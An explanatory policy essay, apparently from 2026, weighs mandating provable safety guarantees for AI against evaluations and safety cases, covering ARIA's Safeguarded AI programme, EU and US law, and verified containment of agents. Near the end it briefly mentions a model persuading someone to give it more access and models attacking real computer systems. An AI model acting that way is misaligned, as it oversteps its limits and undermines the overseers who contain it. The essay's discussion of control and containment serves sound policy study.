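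Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling provable safety the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). They would require even inscrutable systems to supply a safety proof for each action they recommend. Because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, a powerful but untrusted AI system could search for the proof and a small trusted program could check it. They expected AI to make proofs routine, and its recent success with long computer-checked proofs in mathematics supports that expectation.

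Unlike a mathematical theorem, a safety proof needs a world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation.

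A power-grid proof is more likely to fail because its model omits something, such as a line that sags in the heat or an operator who ignores the schedule, than because of new physics. Errors of this kind, in assumptions about sensors and pilots, caused the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. For power grids, supporters of guarantees can convincingly reply that a model may include wide margins for uncertainty, and that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements and switch to a backup when they disagree.

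It is much less convincing for a chatbot that answers questions about viruses. The world model would have to predict what an unknown person will do with an answer, perhaps months later and combined with information from elsewhere. If the prediction is wrong, no sensor will reveal the error in time. Doubts about world models are therefore most serious for bioterrorism and manipulation, which are among the harms a mandate would most need to prevent.

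### What happened to Britain's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put this approach into practice. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a program that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

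In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition just before choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding, for applications such as energy and supply chains, for a more troubling reason. It wrote that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can download a comparable model and run it without one.

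Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together, and will apply them to cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

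ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and nothing in its account suggests that proofs failed technically. But it no longer expects governments and developers to agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. This counts against the premise that rules can bind all serious competitors, and it comes from people who wanted that premise to be true.

### Evaluations and safety cases

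Many who accept the danger would rather improve the evidence developers can already produce than require guarantees. Evaluations work on any model, however it is built, and can test for properties nobody can formalize, such as whether a model gives useful help to someone planning an attack. Developers can then combine such evidence into a single argument called a safety case, which car industry standards also call for.

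Published templates show what this could look like. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites one for cyberattacks, an inability argument in which the developer tries to show that a model can't do serious damage because it fails at tasks an attacker would need to carry out. Such an argument can be strong for a weak model, but it stops working as models improve. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. After a jump like that, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, which is harder to show by testing because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

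Supporters of guarantees are right that this leaves a gap. But a proof would close it only if its specification captured the harm, and a narrow proof might give false confidence. For a general-purpose model in 2026, a regulator has to choose between incomplete evidence about the harms that matter and proof of a much narrower property. The incomplete evidence seems more useful as the main requirement, with proofs added where they are possible.

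Amodei has come to a similar position on regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of the five would require formal guarantees.

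### Whether a mandate would help rivals

Opponents can agree with supporters about the danger and still fear that a mandate would make matters worse. Amodei estimates that American developers lead Chinese developers by no more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States required designs that set its developers back two years, the most capable systems would soon come from companies the rule didn't cover, and American users could reach those systems online or download them.

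Some who want a slowdown use the same numbers to argue for international coordination instead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so countries will probably need an international agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that competitive pressure keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

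Formal guarantees could in principle make such an agreement easier to enforce, because one country could check another's proof without trusting the other's engineers. But inspectors would also need to know that the proof applies to the system actually running. Ammann lists this as an open problem and mentions work on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Until such tools exist, a limit on training compute would probably be easier to check, since inspectors would have to count chips rather than interpret specifications.

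The concern that rivals will overtake a regulated developer is strongest for rules with a high safety tax. A developer keeps most of its lead if a requirement delays it by a few weeks or uses a few percent of its budget. This favours rules that don't require changes to the model's design.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union has the most extensive rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and give regulators a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The report resembles a safety case,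 and the developer may support it with tests alone.

The Act's separate requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, do not apply yet. They call for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A certificate could help show robustness, but the Act does not require one.

No US federal statute requires frontier developers to prove that a model is safe. The White House has a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain closed models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework reportedly did not cover open-source models as of August 2026.

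California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on disclosure and let developers choose what evidence to provide.

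Current law therefore requires developers to describe, test and report. Requiring guarantees would add a new kind of duty.

### Four possible rules

A mandate could take several forms, and they differ greatly in cost:

| Rule | What developers would have to do | Feasible in 2026 | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated architecture | Use an approved type of network | Only for small models | Very high |
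| Mandated performance | Prove a stated property, with any design | Only for narrow properties of small models | Depends on the property |
| Guarantees for critical uses | Prove properties of systems in listed uses | For some simple controllers | Moderate, and limited to those uses |
| Guarantees on surrounding software | Verify the programs that contain and connect a model | For small programs | Low for the model itself |

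A mandated architecture would be easy to inspect but would tie the law to a technology that is still changing. A 2021 rule requiring orthogonal convolutions would have excluded LipNeXt, which uses no convolutions and has since set the records for ℓ2 certificates. A rule requiring sparse weights would rest on the view that dense networks are unreadable, a view that researchers now dispute. No certifiable network comes close to the abilities of a frontier model, so mandating a certifiable architecture would, for now, amount to a ban on frontier models.

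A performance rule would require a property and leave the design to developers, much as aviation regulators limit failures and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. The property is hard to choose because a useless system can satisfy it. A model that refuses every request never helps a terrorist, and a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, so the rule would also have to require usefulness. Regulators would also have to guard against false certificates like those produced by Tobler and colleagues and by Murray.

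Requiring guarantees for critical uses avoids much of this, because engineers can state precise conditions for a narrow task. Verifiers can already handle some small networks of this kind, such as the power-grid predictors in the 2026 contest. A frontier model could design such a network without being verifiable itself. However, a list of regulated uses would do little against cyberattacks or bioterrorism, because attackers would not seek approval, so the rule makes more sense as protection against accidents.

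Verifying the surrounding software has the best record so far. Ammann points to seL4, an operating system core whose code researchers proved correct. In a US military research programme, expert hackers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 withstood them. A developer could use similar software to isolate an AI agent and ensure that it reaches only approved files and network addresses. Dalrymple's leading candidate for ARIA's first demonstration was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

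Writing the proofs takes the most labor. The seL4 team needed about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a 16,000-line program like the one Claude Opus 4.6 recently rewrote on its own would take about 37 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can sharply reduce this labor. Unlike a frontier network, such software can have a precise specification and a structure designed to make proofs possible.

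Verified containment does not make a model's advice correct or stop the model from persuading someone to give it more access. It also stops working once someone runs a stolen or downloaded copy elsewhere. But it addresses a present danger, since Anthropic already has to investigate cases in which models attacked real computer systems. A government could start by requiring proofs for the small programs that guard model weights and control what agents can reach. Anthropic delayed its next model to improve both security and the model's alignment, and these proofs would help only with security.
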